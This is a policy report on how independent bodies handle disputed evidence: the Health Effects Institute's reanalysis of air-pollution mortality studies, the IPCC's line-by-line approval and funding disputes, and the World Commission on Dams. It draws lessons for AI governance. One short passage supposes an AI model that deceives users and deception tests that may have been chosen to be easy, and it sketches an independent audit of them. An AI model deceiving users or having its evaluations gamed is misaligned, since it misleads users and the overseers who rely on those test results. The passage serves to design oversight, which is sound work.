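In 1997 the institute took on a dispute between the regulator and the industry that fund it. Two studies had linked fine particles, which are soot and other matter less than 2.5 micrometres across, to early death. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other risks, it found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville in Ohio, than in the least polluted, Portage in Wisconsin. The American Cancer Society study followed 552,138 adults in 154 cities from 1982 to 1989. Among the 50 cities with data on fine particles, it found a death rate 17% higher in the most polluted than in the least polluted.

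The EPA relied partly on these studies when it set its first national limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists wanted the raw data so that others could check them. Harvard refused because it had promised its participants confidentiality. *Prevailing winds*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes how Douglas Dockery, who led the study, came to Washington to testify and met protesters in white lab coats with signs reading "Harvard, release the data!" The protesters worked for Citizens for a Sound Economy, a group with industry backing.

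The EPA urged Harvard and the Cancer Society to give other analysts access to their data. In April 1997 a Harvard dean wrote to Greenbaum, asked the institute to reanalyse the study and offered it the original data. The Cancer Society then asked to be included. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes what happened next in unusual detail. The institute could move quickly at first because it had already developed its procedure while reanalysing studies of daily deaths.

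In June the board appointed a panel of nine experts to oversee the work. It excluded anyone who had worked on the two studies, but did not automatically exclude people who had spoken publicly about the EPA's limits. Suresh Moolgavkar, who had published criticism of the evidence on particles, joined the panel. Frederick Lipfert, another published critic, joined an advisory board with people from General Motors, Mobil, the United Auto Workers, the EPA and the American Lung Association. The institute also held a workshop for 75 people, including the original investigators and their critics, to decide which objections the reanalysis should test. Critics who had helped choose the tests would find it harder to complain later that the institute had avoided the difficult ones.

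Thirteen teams applied to do the analysis. The panel treated three things as possible conflicts of interest: research meant to advance a position on the particle limits, close ties to the original investigators, and authorship of the EPA's summary of the evidence. It recommended a group of Canadian university researchers led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician at the University of Ottawa, and the board approved the choice in November.

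The parties took until March 1998 to sign a memorandum on access to the data. The original investigators kept ownership of their data. Krewski's team could use all of it but had to work in a secure computing facility, protect the participants' identities, and return or destroy its copies at the end. The institute could show the new analyses to its own reviewers under confidentiality agreements. Neither the institute nor the team could give the original data to anyone else without the investigators' written consent. The investigators answered questions, commented on the plan, and could print a reply in the final report, but they took no part in the analysis.

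### The audit and the tests

Auditors drew random samples of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates from each study and compared them with the computer files. Most of the files matched. In the Six Cities data, a programming error had cut short the follow-up of some participants. This removed about 1% of the total years of observation, with the largest losses in two of the cleaner cities. In the Cancer Society data, programming errors had left out 5,421 deaths among women. Correcting the mistakes generally raised the estimated risks slightly but did not materially change the results.

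The auditors couldn't check everything. The original database of pollution measurements for the Six Cities no longer existed. The Cancer Society had destroyed its paper questionnaires after microfilming them, and it had no raw pollution data. Krewski's team therefore built a new set of pollution figures for the Cancer Society study from government records, and got essentially the same results with it.

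The team then recalculated the relative risk in each study, which is the death rate in the most polluted city divided by the rate in the least polluted. A relative risk of 1.26 means a death rate 26% higher. After correcting the errors, the team got 1.28 for the Six Cities study, against the published 1.26, and 1.18 for the Cancer Society study, against 1.17.

Repeating a calculation shows only that the original investigators calculated correctly, but the critics mainly argued that something other than fine particles, such as smoking, poverty or jobs in dusty factories, explained the deaths. The team therefore changed the assumptions one after another, adding exercise, lung function, marital status and finer measures of smoking and occupation. The risks for deaths from all causes barely changed.

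Other changes made more difference. The original Six Cities analysis had used average pollution over the study period, although the air was getting cleaner. When Krewski's team let pollution vary from year to year, the relative risk fell from 1.31 to 1.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.32. The association also depended on education. Among people in the Six Cities who had not finished high school, the relative risk was 1.45, and among those who had gone beyond high school it was 0.97, which suggests no effect. The reviewers listed possible reasons, such as diet, health care and exposure to other people's smoke, but could not tell which was right.

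The most awkward result concerned sulphur dioxide, a gas given off when coal burns. The team tested 20 characteristics of whole cities in the Cancer Society data, from income to the hardness of the water, and only two markedly weakened the link between particles and deaths. Adding population change reduced the relative risk from 1.18 to 1.07. Adding sulphur dioxide reduced it to 1.03, with an interval of 0.95 to 1.13, so the data were then compatible with no effect of fine particles. Sulphur dioxide and fine particles tend to rise and fall together, because much of both comes from burning fuel, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. The team concluded that more than one component of city air probably contributed to the deaths. Which pollutants are responsible matters a good deal to a regulator deciding what to limit and to the industry that will pay for the limits.

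A special panel of the Review Committee then criticised both the original study and the reanalysis. It wrote that six cities were too few to justify the kind of regression the Harvard team had used. Fine particles spread over whole regions, while sulphur dioxide stays closer to its source, so the panel warned that Krewski's adjustments for geography might have removed too much of the particles' effect compared with that of sulphur dioxide. It added that no single study of this kind could prove that air pollution caused deaths. Overall, it concluded that the reanalysis had confirmed the quality of the data and had not substantively altered the original finding.

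At the time, 28 vehicle and engine makers supplied about half of the institute's money, and a report they helped pay for confirmed the main evidence for a regulation that many in industry opposed. This is better evidence of independence than anything in the institute's charter, although the manufacturers may have found the finding easier to accept because the particles also came from power stations and factories.

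### The people it did not persuade

Some opponents of the particle limits accepted the arithmetic but denied that it justified the regulation. In *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5) Standards, Lung Disease, and Mortality*, published by the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Arnett (2010) called relative risks of 1.26 and 1.17 a weak association and put the cost of the limits at $70 billion or more a year. Arnett has a point, since an unmeasured difference between cities can more easily produce a small relative risk than a large one. But a small relative risk can still mean many deaths when nearly everyone is exposed.

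Other critics questioned the original data. Fox News' *The EPA's Secret Science*, an opinion column, objected that the Cancer Society had relied on 70,000 volunteers to question their friends, relatives and neighbours, and that nobody had verified the answers. The reanalysis could not resolve this objection, because an audit can show that a computer file matches a questionnaire but not that the person who filled it in told the truth. The review panel itself noted that the participants were whiter and better educated than Americans in general.

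The epidemiologist James Enstrom went further and did his own reanalysis. His 2017 paper, *Fine Particulate Matter and Total Mortality in Cancer Prevention Study Cohort Reanalysis*, used the Cancer Society's original questionnaires with deaths from 1982 to 1988 and reported no significant relationship between fine particles and total deaths. He accused the earlier analysts, including Krewski's team, of selecting their data. Pope, Krewski and colleagues replied in *Fine Particulate Air Pollution and Mortality* that he had used about 16,000 deaths, while later studies of the same people had 237,000. They also said he had assigned participants pollution levels based on where the volunteers who recruited them worked for the Society, although volunteers sometimes lived in a different state from their recruits. Such mismatches tend to hide a real effect. Enstrom's *Response to Criticism of "Fine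 Particulate Matter and Total Mortality"* says that the critics "did not identify a single error".

The objection about matching seems serious, and two decades of larger studies support Pope and colleagues. But three of the six people who signed that reply, including Krewski, had been on the reanalysis team in 2000. They had come to the data as outsiders and later became co-authors with C. Arden Pope, who had led the original Cancer Society study. This was not improper, since people who know a dataset well are the natural ones to extend it. However, an outside analyst's independence does not last indefinitely, and by 2017 a sceptic could no longer regard Krewski as an outsider.

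Critics in Congress and at the EPA turned the complaint about confidential data into a campaign against "secret science". Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* connects the campaign to the costs that the findings threatened to impose on power plants. In 2018 the EPA proposed to restrict its own use of studies whose data were not publicly available, and in 2020 the institute filed a formal response. The EPA adopted a version of the rule in January 2021, and a federal court threw it out within weeks. The critics treated data as secret unless the public could see them, even if an independent team had been given access. A compromise over access works only if the parties agree in advance to accept it as sufficient.

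The evidence has held up in court. *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks* (Jones, 2026) reports that the EPA tightened the annual limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre in 2024, and that a federal appeals court upheld the new limit in June 2026. But *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports that the agency has given up its longstanding practice of putting a money value on better health when it sets pollution limits. If the agency counts only the costs of preventing deaths from dirty air, research on those deaths has less influence on its decisions. A sponsor can therefore reduce the influence of an institute's findings without disputing them.

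### What the accounts show

In congressional testimony titled *Producing Credible Science for Decisions*, Greenbaum (2012) credited the Health Effects Institute's reputation partly to "joint and balanced funding". Readers can check the balance in the institute's *Annual Report 2025*. The table gives the main sources of income, in millions of dollars, for financial years ending on 30 June.

| Source of income | 2024 | 2025 |
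|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the core programme on air pollution | 4.30 | 2.22 |
| EPA contracts for energy research | 2.38 | 5.14 |
| Industry contributions | 5.27 | 5.25 |
| All other income | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| Total | 12.97 | 13.25 |

The total hardly changed, but its make-up did. The EPA's share of core grants and industry contributions combined fell from 45% to 30%, while industry's rose from 55% to 70%. With the energy contracts included, the EPA's share rose from 56% to 58%. Critics who distrust the carmakers can therefore leave out the energy contracts and say that industry supplies 70% of the money, while those who distrust the government can include them and say that the EPA supplies most of it. The 70% figure may somewhat overstate industry's share of the core programme, because the accounts do not separate carmakers from the oil companies that also support the institute.

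An EPA grant, like other US federal grants, generally supports work that the recipient has proposed, while a contract buys work that the agency wants done. The institute has separate research and review committees for energy, which should protect the results, but an institute that replaces grants with contracts may still lose some freedom to choose its questions.

The accounts do not explain why the core grants fell. The EPA has since awarded a new grant of $15 million over five years from September 2025, or $3 million a year. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) lists the agency's funding for 2015 to 2020 as $25 million, or $5 million a year, so the new rate is 40% lower before adjusting for inflation. If industry keeps paying what it pays now, the EPA will provide about 36% of their combined funding. HigherGov's record lists the new grant under three of the agency's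 goals: clean air, land and water; American energy dominance; and bringing back car industry jobs. The same research can evidently serve an administration with priorities very different from those of 1980.

The institute has small reserves. It spent $15.74 million in the 2025 financial year, about $1.31 million a month, and ended the year with net assets of $5.88 million, enough to cover four and a half months. Donors have restricted most of that to particular purposes, and the $2.09 million the institute can spend freely would last about seven weeks. Net assets were $10.56 million two years earlier. All of the 2025 decline came from restricted funds, so the institute may simply have been spending money that donors gave earlier for specific projects. Still, it could not continue for long in its current form if either main funder left.

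### Criticisms and replies

The institute is slow. In its first six years it started 49 projects and finished four. More than three years passed between Harvard's letter and the publication of the reanalysis, and the EPA's limits were in place for most of that time. Part of that delay, though, came from making the reanalysis credible. It took almost a year to find a panel acceptable to both sides, choose a team and agree terms for the data before the analysis began. The institute aimed to finish in time for the EPA's next review of the limits, due in 2002, and met that deadline.

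The institute's questions can be narrow. Its sponsors help to set priorities, and it studies what pollution does to health, not whether cities should have fewer cars, so a group campaigning for public transport would find little in its reports about the choice it cares about most. However, the sponsors' interests have not confined the institute to harmless topics, and it now funds studies of whether regulations work. One of these, led by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University, found that national limits on exhaust had probably reduced poor birth outcomes, while short-term local measures against congestion had done little.

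The institute's silence on policy is more debatable, because the people who understand the evidence best leave its interpretation to lobbyists. A legislator who wants to know whether a limit of 9 is better than 12 will get a careful account of the risks but no recommendation. The institute does answer questions of fact, and declines only to say what should be done, which also depends on values and costs. That distinguishes it from the tobacco industry's advisers, who avoided the factual question of whether smoking causes lung cancer, though its silence may look similarly evasive.

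The institute's dependence on two sponsors is a harder criticism to answer. It has found other supporters, including UNICEF, the World Bank and several foundations, but they mostly support its work outside the United States. Two opposed sponsors can deter each other from interfering, because each knows that the other will object. If one of them loses interest, however, the institute is left dependent on the other. Environmental groups and people who live beside busy roads also have no vote on the board. They must trust the EPA to represent them, and their trust will vary with who runs it.

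### What would carry over to AI

Much of the Health Effects Institute's structure does not depend on its subject. A company and a government could agree on a board for an AI institute and let the board appoint scientists without further approval. One group could choose the studies and another could review the results. The institute could publish every result with a commentary. Some proposals for verifying AI systems copy this structure.

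An institute for AI could conduct a similar reanalysis. An AI company might publish tests showing that its model rarely deceives users, while critics suspect that it chose easy tests. The institute could recruit a new team, ask critics to help list the objections, and give the team the company's transcripts and test software. Auditors would check a random sample of transcripts against the reported scores. The team would rerun the tests, then vary the instructions, the scoring rules and the definition of deception to see which changes altered the result. A secure facility and a memorandum could protect trade secrets much as they protected medical records in the earlier reanalysis.

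The Health Effects Institute's arrangement would be difficult to copy for AI because a sponsoring company would own the disputed evidence and could replace the model halfway through a study. Researchers can study smoking and city air without the industry's permission. In 1997 the disputed data belonged to Harvard and the Cancer Society, which were not sponsors and wanted the reanalysis to vindicate their work.

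The 1998 memorandum would therefore need different terms for AI. It let the owners of the data refuse to share them with anyone else, which was reasonable when the purpose was to protect patients. In AI, the same clause would let a company under investigation block a second opinion. An agreement would have to specify the exact version of the model, keep it available until the review was over, and allow another team to repeat the work. It would also have to bind the company before anyone knew the results and require that any withdrawal be made public.

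The law gave carmakers a reason to join, because it required them to do the research whether or not they shared the cost. An AI company with no such duty can test its own models instead, so it will probably join a similar institute only if the terms are mild.

An institute studying AI would also have less time. Three years is tolerable for a study of city air, but an AI company may have replaced a model several times in that period. The institute could shorten the delay by settling its board, list of reviewers and terms of access before a dispute begins. It would still be better suited to questions that outlast a single model, such as whether a common method of testing for deception works, than to deciding whether a company should release a product next month.

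Only the carmakers and the EPA had to accept the Health Effects Institute's chair. An AI forum has more parties to satisfy, and if each could veto the board, they might never agree on one. If only the companies and a government chose the board, as the carmakers and the EPA did, critics would have no more say than the American Lung Association had in 1997, when it held a seat on an advisory board.

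## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change: assessment approved by governments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) needs the agreement of 195 governments, including oil exporters and island states that expect to lose land to the sea, while the Health Effects Institute needs the agreement of one agency and a few dozen companies. Two UN bodies, one for weather and one for the environment, set up the IPCC in 1988. Every five to seven years it assesses published research, but it does none of its own. Three working groups each write one volume of the assessment, covering the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (limiting emissions).

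### How a report is made

Governments have most of their influence at the beginning and end of an assessment. Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2013), they decide whether to prepare a report and agree its scope, outline, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. A bureau elected by the governments chooses from the nominees and can add other experts. It must aim for a range of scientific views, a mix of newcomers and veterans, and authors from developing countries.

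The panel doesn't pay the authors. Their institutions support them, and their home governments usually cover their travel, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American withdrawal from UN climate bodies. For the physical science volume of 2013, Hicks and Ward counted 209 lead authors and 50 review editors from 39 countries, as well as more than 600 contributors.

Experts comment on the first draft, and governments and experts comment together on the second. The authors answer each comment in writing, and when the report is finished the panel publishes the drafts, the comments and the answers. Anyone who thinks the authors dismissed an objection too easily can read how they answered it.

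Finally, delegates and authors meet to approve the Summary for Policymakers, the only part that most officials read. The delegates go through it line by line, and all the governments present must consent to each line. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes the IPCC authors as the designated judges of whether a proposed change fits the underlying report. According to Live Science, the authors can veto text they consider inaccurate.

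Governments scrutinize the chapters much less. According to an IPCC factsheet (2024), they "accept" the chapters as a balanced account without discussing the wording.

In 1990, lobbyists for oil and coal companies attended the first approval meetings alongside environmental groups, and both could suggest wording. During the next assessment, a co-chair asked them to leave the floor to governments. A company that wants a sentence changed now needs a government to propose the change.

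### A section cut in Berlin

In April 2014 government delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary on mitigation. One section covered international cooperation, including research on the design of climate agreements. The same governments were then negotiating the agreement they would adopt in Paris the following year, so a sentence about which kinds of treaties were effective could help or hurt a country's position in those talks.

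The draft section had a series of headline statements, each followed by explanations and examples. When delegates could not agree on it, the chairs passed it to a smaller contact group. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led the underlying chapter, wrote in an open letter to the organisers that the group would approve the section only without text that made any government uncomfortable. This meant deleting almost 75% of it, including nearly all the explanations and examples. Stavins suggested that Summary *by* Policymakers would be a better name for the document. A single objection can halt the whole approval, so one or two countries were sometimes enough to remove a sentence.

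The authors' veto was little help, because deleting a true sentence doesn't make the remaining ones false. Hughes likewise finds that the authors limit how delegates can rewrite a summary but can't always stop sentences from becoming vaguer or disappearing. The fiercest struggle so far over how to group countries also took place at the Berlin meeting. Figures in the draft grouped countries by income and showed how much of the recent growth in emissions came from the better-off developing countries. Some of those countries feared that the grouping would be used against them in the treaty talks, and the figures were removed from the summary.

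Delegates cannot delete anything from the chapters in this way. ECO Magazine points out that the approved section on cooperation was much shorter than the version in the report's technical summary, so people went to the longer text to see what was missing. Objecting may therefore backfire on a government that wants to suppress a finding journalists are already watching. But the authors Hughes interviewed believed that hardly anyone except reviewers, colleagues and students reads a whole chapter, so a finding that remains only there has lost most of its audience.

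### What approval buys

In return for this influence, governments give up some of their freedom to dispute the science. A delegate who has agreed to every line of a summary can't easily claim in the next round of treaty talks that the summary's findings are wrong. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) cites research attributing a "perceived binding force" to the summaries in those negotiations.

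By approving a summary, governments commit only to its findings. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a report on the effects of 1.5°C of global warming, which they had requested through the UN climate convention. Two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference in Poland "welcome" the report and would agree only to "note" it.

Approval also makes up for some of the imbalance in who writes the summaries. Hughes found that 14 countries supplied 60% of the authors who drafted the summaries for the fifth and sixth assessments, and that the United States, Germany and Britain alone supplied 34%. For many developing countries, the approval meeting is the best chance to challenge how richer countries' scientists have framed the problem. The arguments in Berlin were partly about national advantage and partly about whose categories the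 world would use. In Cash and colleagues' terms, line-by-line approval makes the summary more legitimate but somewhat less salient, because useful detail is the first thing to be cut.

### Whether the panel understates risk

A body that needs everyone's consent might play down bad news. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues reviewed comparisons of climate projections with what had happened since. They found some overestimates but more underestimates, especially in the panel's volumes on physical science, and concluded that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They attributed this to a scientific culture of restraint and scepticism, in which a dramatic claim needs more proof than a mild one.

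Sea level is their best example. The 2007 assessment projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the authors found no adequate basis in the literature for estimating it. They disclosed the omission, but a hurried reader could easily take 59 centimetres for the worst case. In 2012 Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues reported that satellites had measured a rise of 3.2 millimetres a year since 1993, compared with the panel's best estimate of 2.0 for the same period.

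In this case the caution came from the scientists, before any delegate saw the text. They gave a number only for the part of the rise they knew how to calculate, because they could agree on that part.

Other tests have been more favourable to the panel. Rahmstorf's group found that temperatures had risen about as fast as projected. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007, including those in the panel's first four assessments. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did after the researchers allowed for differences between the assumed and actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues checked the panel's sea-level projection from the mid-1990s. It had put the most likely rise over 30 years at almost 8 centimetres, and the actual rise was about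 9. However, the projection had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, and it came close partly because other errors offset this one.

The panel's central estimates have therefore been fairly good, but the charge of excessive caution is more convincing for extreme outcomes. In 2022, Florian Jehn and colleagues counted mentions of different levels of warming in the reports and found that warming of 3°C or more was covered less than its likelihood warrants. This is a worrying precedent for AI, where the main dispute is about extreme outcomes and nobody has 30 years of measurements to check a forecast against.

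### The sceptics' complaint and the crisis of 2009–10

People who doubt that climate change is dangerous make the opposite complaint, that the panel excludes them. Its procedures require authors to identify competing views that have "significant scientific or technical support". The authors themselves decide what counts as significant, so the rule does little to reassure sceptics who think the authors all share an outlook.

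In November 2009 someone published more than 1,000 emails stolen from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, and some seemed to prove the sceptics right. Phil Jones, who directed the unit and helped lead one of the panel's chapters, thought two papers were poor and wrote in 2004 that he and a colleague would "keep them out somehow". The final chapter cited both papers, and two prominent sceptics, Richard Lindzen and John Christy, had been lead authors of the 2001 assessment. The panel had evidently not excluded sceptics altogether, but Jones's email showed that an author might want to. An inquiry led by Sir Muir Russell, a former civil servant, reported in 2010 that the scientists' honesty was not in doubt but that they had repeatedly failed to be open.

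A few weeks later the panel had to admit a mistake in its 2007 volume on impacts, which warned that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Glaciers of that size could not melt so fast. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 interview in *New Scientist*. When an Indian government paper questioned the alarm over the glaciers in late 2009, Rajendra Pachauri, the panel's chair, dismissed it as "voodoo science". In January 2010 the panel expressed regret for the claim.

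The date appeared in a chapter but not in the Summary for Policymakers, so delegates had not reviewed it line by line. They might have missed it anyway. But reviewers had raised doubts about the passage, and the authors had not dealt with them properly. Publishing every review comment does not ensure that someone checks whether the authors acted on it.

The UN secretary-general and Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The reviewers, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported in August 2010 that the process had been successful overall but that its management had not kept up with its size. The panel had no policy on conflicts of interest, although critics were attacking Pachauri over his links with companies. The impacts summary assigned high confidence to some statements supported by little evidence. The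 reviewers wanted stronger review editors, a chair who served for only one assessment, and an executive committee with three independent members that could act between the governments' meetings.

In 2011 the governments adopted a conflict of interest policy and a protocol for investigating and correcting alleged errors. They also limited future chairs to a single term. Pachauri, who had held the post since 2002, stayed until 2015. The governments accepted rules for the scientists more readily than outsiders in the leadership. They created the executive committee, but filled it with the panel's own office-holders and left out the independent members.

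### The United States leaves

The panel depends on voluntary contributions and spends about $9 million a year, according to e-mc2.gr's *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. Carbon Brief calculates that the United States has given about $67 million since the panel began, around 30% of the total and more than four times as much as the next-largest direct contributor, the European Union.

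In early 2025 the Trump administration kept its officials away from a session in Hangzhou, the first the United States had missed since 1988. NASA, the US space agency, ended a contract for the mitigation working group's support staff. The government nominated no authors for the seventh assessment and made no contribution that year. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the panel and 65 other international bodies. The panel has no formal procedure for leaving, so in practice the order confirmed what the government was already doing.

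The US departure has hurt the panel's finances more than its science. American universities and other organisations nominate authors themselves, and 55 authors with US affiliations are working on the three volumes, with charities helping to pay for their travel. As things stand, the US government will have no say in the wording. The lost money, about $2 million a year, is harder to replace, and the panel's trust fund has lost roughly 30% of its value in recent years. Still, five or six other countries could close the gap for less than half a million dollars each, and other governments stepped in when the first Trump administration cut its contributions in 2017. In spring 2026 the panel's chair, Jim Skea, said he had no "existential angst" about the finances.

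### Six meetings without a timetable

By December Skea was calling the situation "existential", mainly because of a dispute among the governments that had stayed. They disagree about whether all three volumes should appear in time for the second global stocktake, their 2028 review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement. Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries want the volumes by then, as Basu (2026) explains in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time, and argue that haste would weaken the science and make it harder for countries with few experts to take part.

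Both sides have a case. The panel selected the authors only in August 2025, and a country with few climate scientists will struggle to review three volumes in a few months. But a government that dislikes the likely findings on emissions also benefits if they come out after the stocktake. Outsiders cannot tell which motive matters more, because both lead to the same request.

*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) sets out the four options left when talks in Addis Ababa broke down in October. It was the sixth session in a row to end without a timetable. The fastest option would publish the three volumes in May, July and September 2028. The slowest would publish the second in April 2029 and the third in July 2029. The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, so only the volume on physical science would be ready for it under any of the four schedules.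 The dispute is over whether the other two will come out before the political phase ends at a summit in late 2028.

The timetable dispute then spread to the budget, because some governments objected to spending plans that seemed to favour one schedule. The panel still had money, but the secretariat may not spend it without an agreed budget, as Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explained in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December talks. Any one government could therefore have halted much of the panel's work in January 2027.

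Governments met online in early December and agreed a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise". More than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it difficult for them to join online, and a negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten African countries managed to take part. The panel announced that it could continue work on all planned reports. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, called the announcement "misleading" and said the work would go on "under very difficult conditions".

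The governments put off deciding the timetable until they meet in Singapore in March 2027. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting recalls that Skea had said all three volumes could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed a schedule before the end of 2026. If Skea was right, the countries that wanted a slower schedule have already got one without having to persuade the others, because the decision needs everyone's consent.

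### What AI researchers have taken from the panel

Several AI initiatives take the climate panel as a model, including the International AI Safety Report and a scientific panel at the United Nations. Many people produce evidence about AI, and a few bodies summarise it, but Bommasani thinks nobody works out what AI scientists as a group agree on. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, do this. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, so the conference can bring together a larger share of the field than any committee.

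Bommasani suggests starting with cheap pilots: a working group that meets throughout the year, a category for papers that try to resolve conflicting evidence, and debates at the conference with surveys before and after to see whether opinions changed. The first topics would be technical questions that policy depends on. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them with "state of the art" methods, but scientists have not agreed on what those are. They also disagree about whether the amount of computation used to train a model is a good way to decide which models the law should cover.

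Bommasani responds to the objection that AI researchers are too divided by arguing that climate scientists also disagreed strongly and reached consensus only through sustained effort. People who can't agree on how dangerous AI is may still agree on what to measure. Bommasani also accepts that seeking consensus can push extreme possibilities aside, and that AI experts disagree most about those possibilities.

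The plan copies the scientists' role in the climate panel but leaves out the governments' role. NeurIPS could work much faster without line-by-line approval, and no delegate could delete three-quarters of a section. But no government would have committed itself to the result, so a minister who disliked a NeurIPS consensus could simply ignore it. The conference also depends heavily on money from the AI industry, and industry researchers help to run it. Bommasani believes it can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. That may be too hopeful, since a reviewer with a conflict can step aside from one paper, while a statement on which tests developers must run would affect the employers of many of its drafters.

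In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also report mixed views, from a workshop they held with 22 experts on how to estimate the probability and scale of harm from AI, for instance from cyberattacks. Participants liked the idea of a body to compare risk models built by separate teams, as the climate panel does, and give policymakers one overall account. But they warned that the panel's need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates of risk, and that its reports had understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of projections. Frontier companies and their governments would have similar reasons to push estimates down.

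The warning about understatement is only partly fair to the climate panel, because its temperature projections have done well. But estimates of AI risk might be too low even without political pressure. Workshop participants noted that current models cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm, so many of them give a lower bound on the total risk. An assessment body could repeat the mistake over sea level if it published the sum of the modeled risks and readers took it for the total risk.

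Jackson and colleagues don't claim to know how to protect such a body from pressure while keeping the broad participation that would make people accept it. They expect a smaller, more specialised group to be more effective but to have more trouble winning trust and getting the information it needs. The climate panel can work from published research, but an AI panel might need test results that companies could withhold without objecting to any line of the report.

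## The World Commission on Dams: industry and opponents on one commission

The twelve members of the World Commission on Dams agreed on its report between 1998 and 2000 and signed it in their own names. Governments had no vote on the text, whereas they approve every line of the climate panel's summaries. One commissioner ran an engineering company that supplied equipment for dams, another had been president of the dam builders' professional association, and a third went on hunger strike against a dam while serving on the commission.

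In *A Watershed in Global Governance* (2001), Dubash, Dupar and colleagues describe the commission's inner workings, which they followed as they happened. They had some ties to the commission, because one of the three organisations behind their study sat on its advisory forum and the commission paid to translate and distribute their findings, though not for the research. They think the commission is worth copying, but they also record many of its failures.

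### Two readings of fifty dams

Large dams can irrigate fields, generate power and hold back floods, but their reservoirs can submerge the homes of thousands of people. By the early 1990s, protests had spread from river valleys in India and Brazil to the World Bank, the largest single funder of large dams. According to Water Power Magazine's *Revisiting the debate on large dams*, the Bank pulled out of the Sardar Sarovar dam on India's Narmada River in 1993, after an independent review found serious flaws in the handling of its social and environmental effects. The next year, 326 groups from 44 countries demanded that the Bank stop funding large dams until outsiders had reviewed the ones it had already funded.

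The Bank reviewed 50 of the dams itself. By its current standards, 26% were unacceptable and 48% were "potentially acceptable", leaving 13 dams that were acceptable as they stood. In 1996 the Bank concluded that most of the dams had done more good than harm and that it should go on funding them. International Rivers Network, a Californian campaign group, used the same figures to stress that only 13 were acceptable. It argued that builders rarely repaired the damage once a dam was finished, so the Bank had no good reason to expect the potentially acceptable ones to improve.

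In April 1997 the Bank and the World Conservation Union, which has both governments and campaign groups as members, brought 39 people to Gland in Switzerland to discuss the review. The Union had agreed to take part only if the guests ranged from the most radical activists to the most conservative companies. The Bank needed a partner that dam opponents trusted, and companies came partly because protests had nearly halted dam building. After two days the participants agreed on an independent commission, which campaigners had long demanded. It would review large dams everywhere, including those the Bank had not funded, and write standards for future ones.

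### Bargaining over twelve seats

The agreement at Gland did not make clear who would choose the commissioners. Staff of the Bank and the Union expected to do so, after taking advice. They began with the chair, Kader Asmal, whom everybody could accept for different reasons. Asmal was South Africa's water minister and, as he recalls in the preface to the World Commission on Dams' *Dams and Development*, had authorised the next stage of one of the southern hemisphere's largest dams. This reassured governments and industry. Campaigners knew him as an opponent of apartheid, and accepted him on the understanding that the vice-chair would be someone they trusted completely.

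The campaigners called the first list of other commissioners "an insult" because it had several people from the dam industry and nobody who directly represented displaced communities. Over the next three months, the campaigners threatened to leave, the organisers threatened to go ahead without full agreement, and Asmal threatened to resign. In January 1998 the organisers let a few people from the opposing sides join the selection, and this larger group agreed on twelve names. The main addition was Medha Patkar, a founder of the movement against the Narmada dams.

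Patkar's seat kept other opponents involved. A Brazilian movement of people affected by dams thought most of the commissioners favoured dams and regarded one as an old enemy. It almost left, but one activist explained that it stayed because "if the Save the Narmada was participating we had to participate too". About 600 Brazilians affected by dams later came to the commission's hearing in São Paulo.

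Industry bargained less well, because few companies had realised that the commission might matter to them. The first nominee from the International Commission on Large Dams, the builders' association, withdrew over pay, and some members had doubts about his replacement, Jan Veltrop. The other industry commissioner, Göran Lindahl, was chief executive of Asea Brown Boveri, which gave up much of its hydropower business while the commission was at work. Lindahl offered to give up his seat to someone from another company, but the other commissioners thought it was too late to replace him. Both industry commissioners signed the final report, but industry still felt poorly represented.

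Several commissioners worked for governments, but they sat as individuals, and the World Bank had no seat. Dubash and colleagues think that campaigners would have left if governments or the Bank had played a larger part. This is plausible, since the campaigners objected to those institutions' policies. But limiting the institutions' role also meant that the people who would have to carry out the recommendations had little say in them.

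### Many donors, mostly of one kind

The commission planned to finish in about two years and then dissolve. A body that will soon dissolve has less reason to please whoever might renew its funding. The commission also had an advisory forum of 68 organisations, which met three times, the last after the report came out. Campaign groups and organisations of affected people held 29% of the forum's places, and government agencies held 8%.

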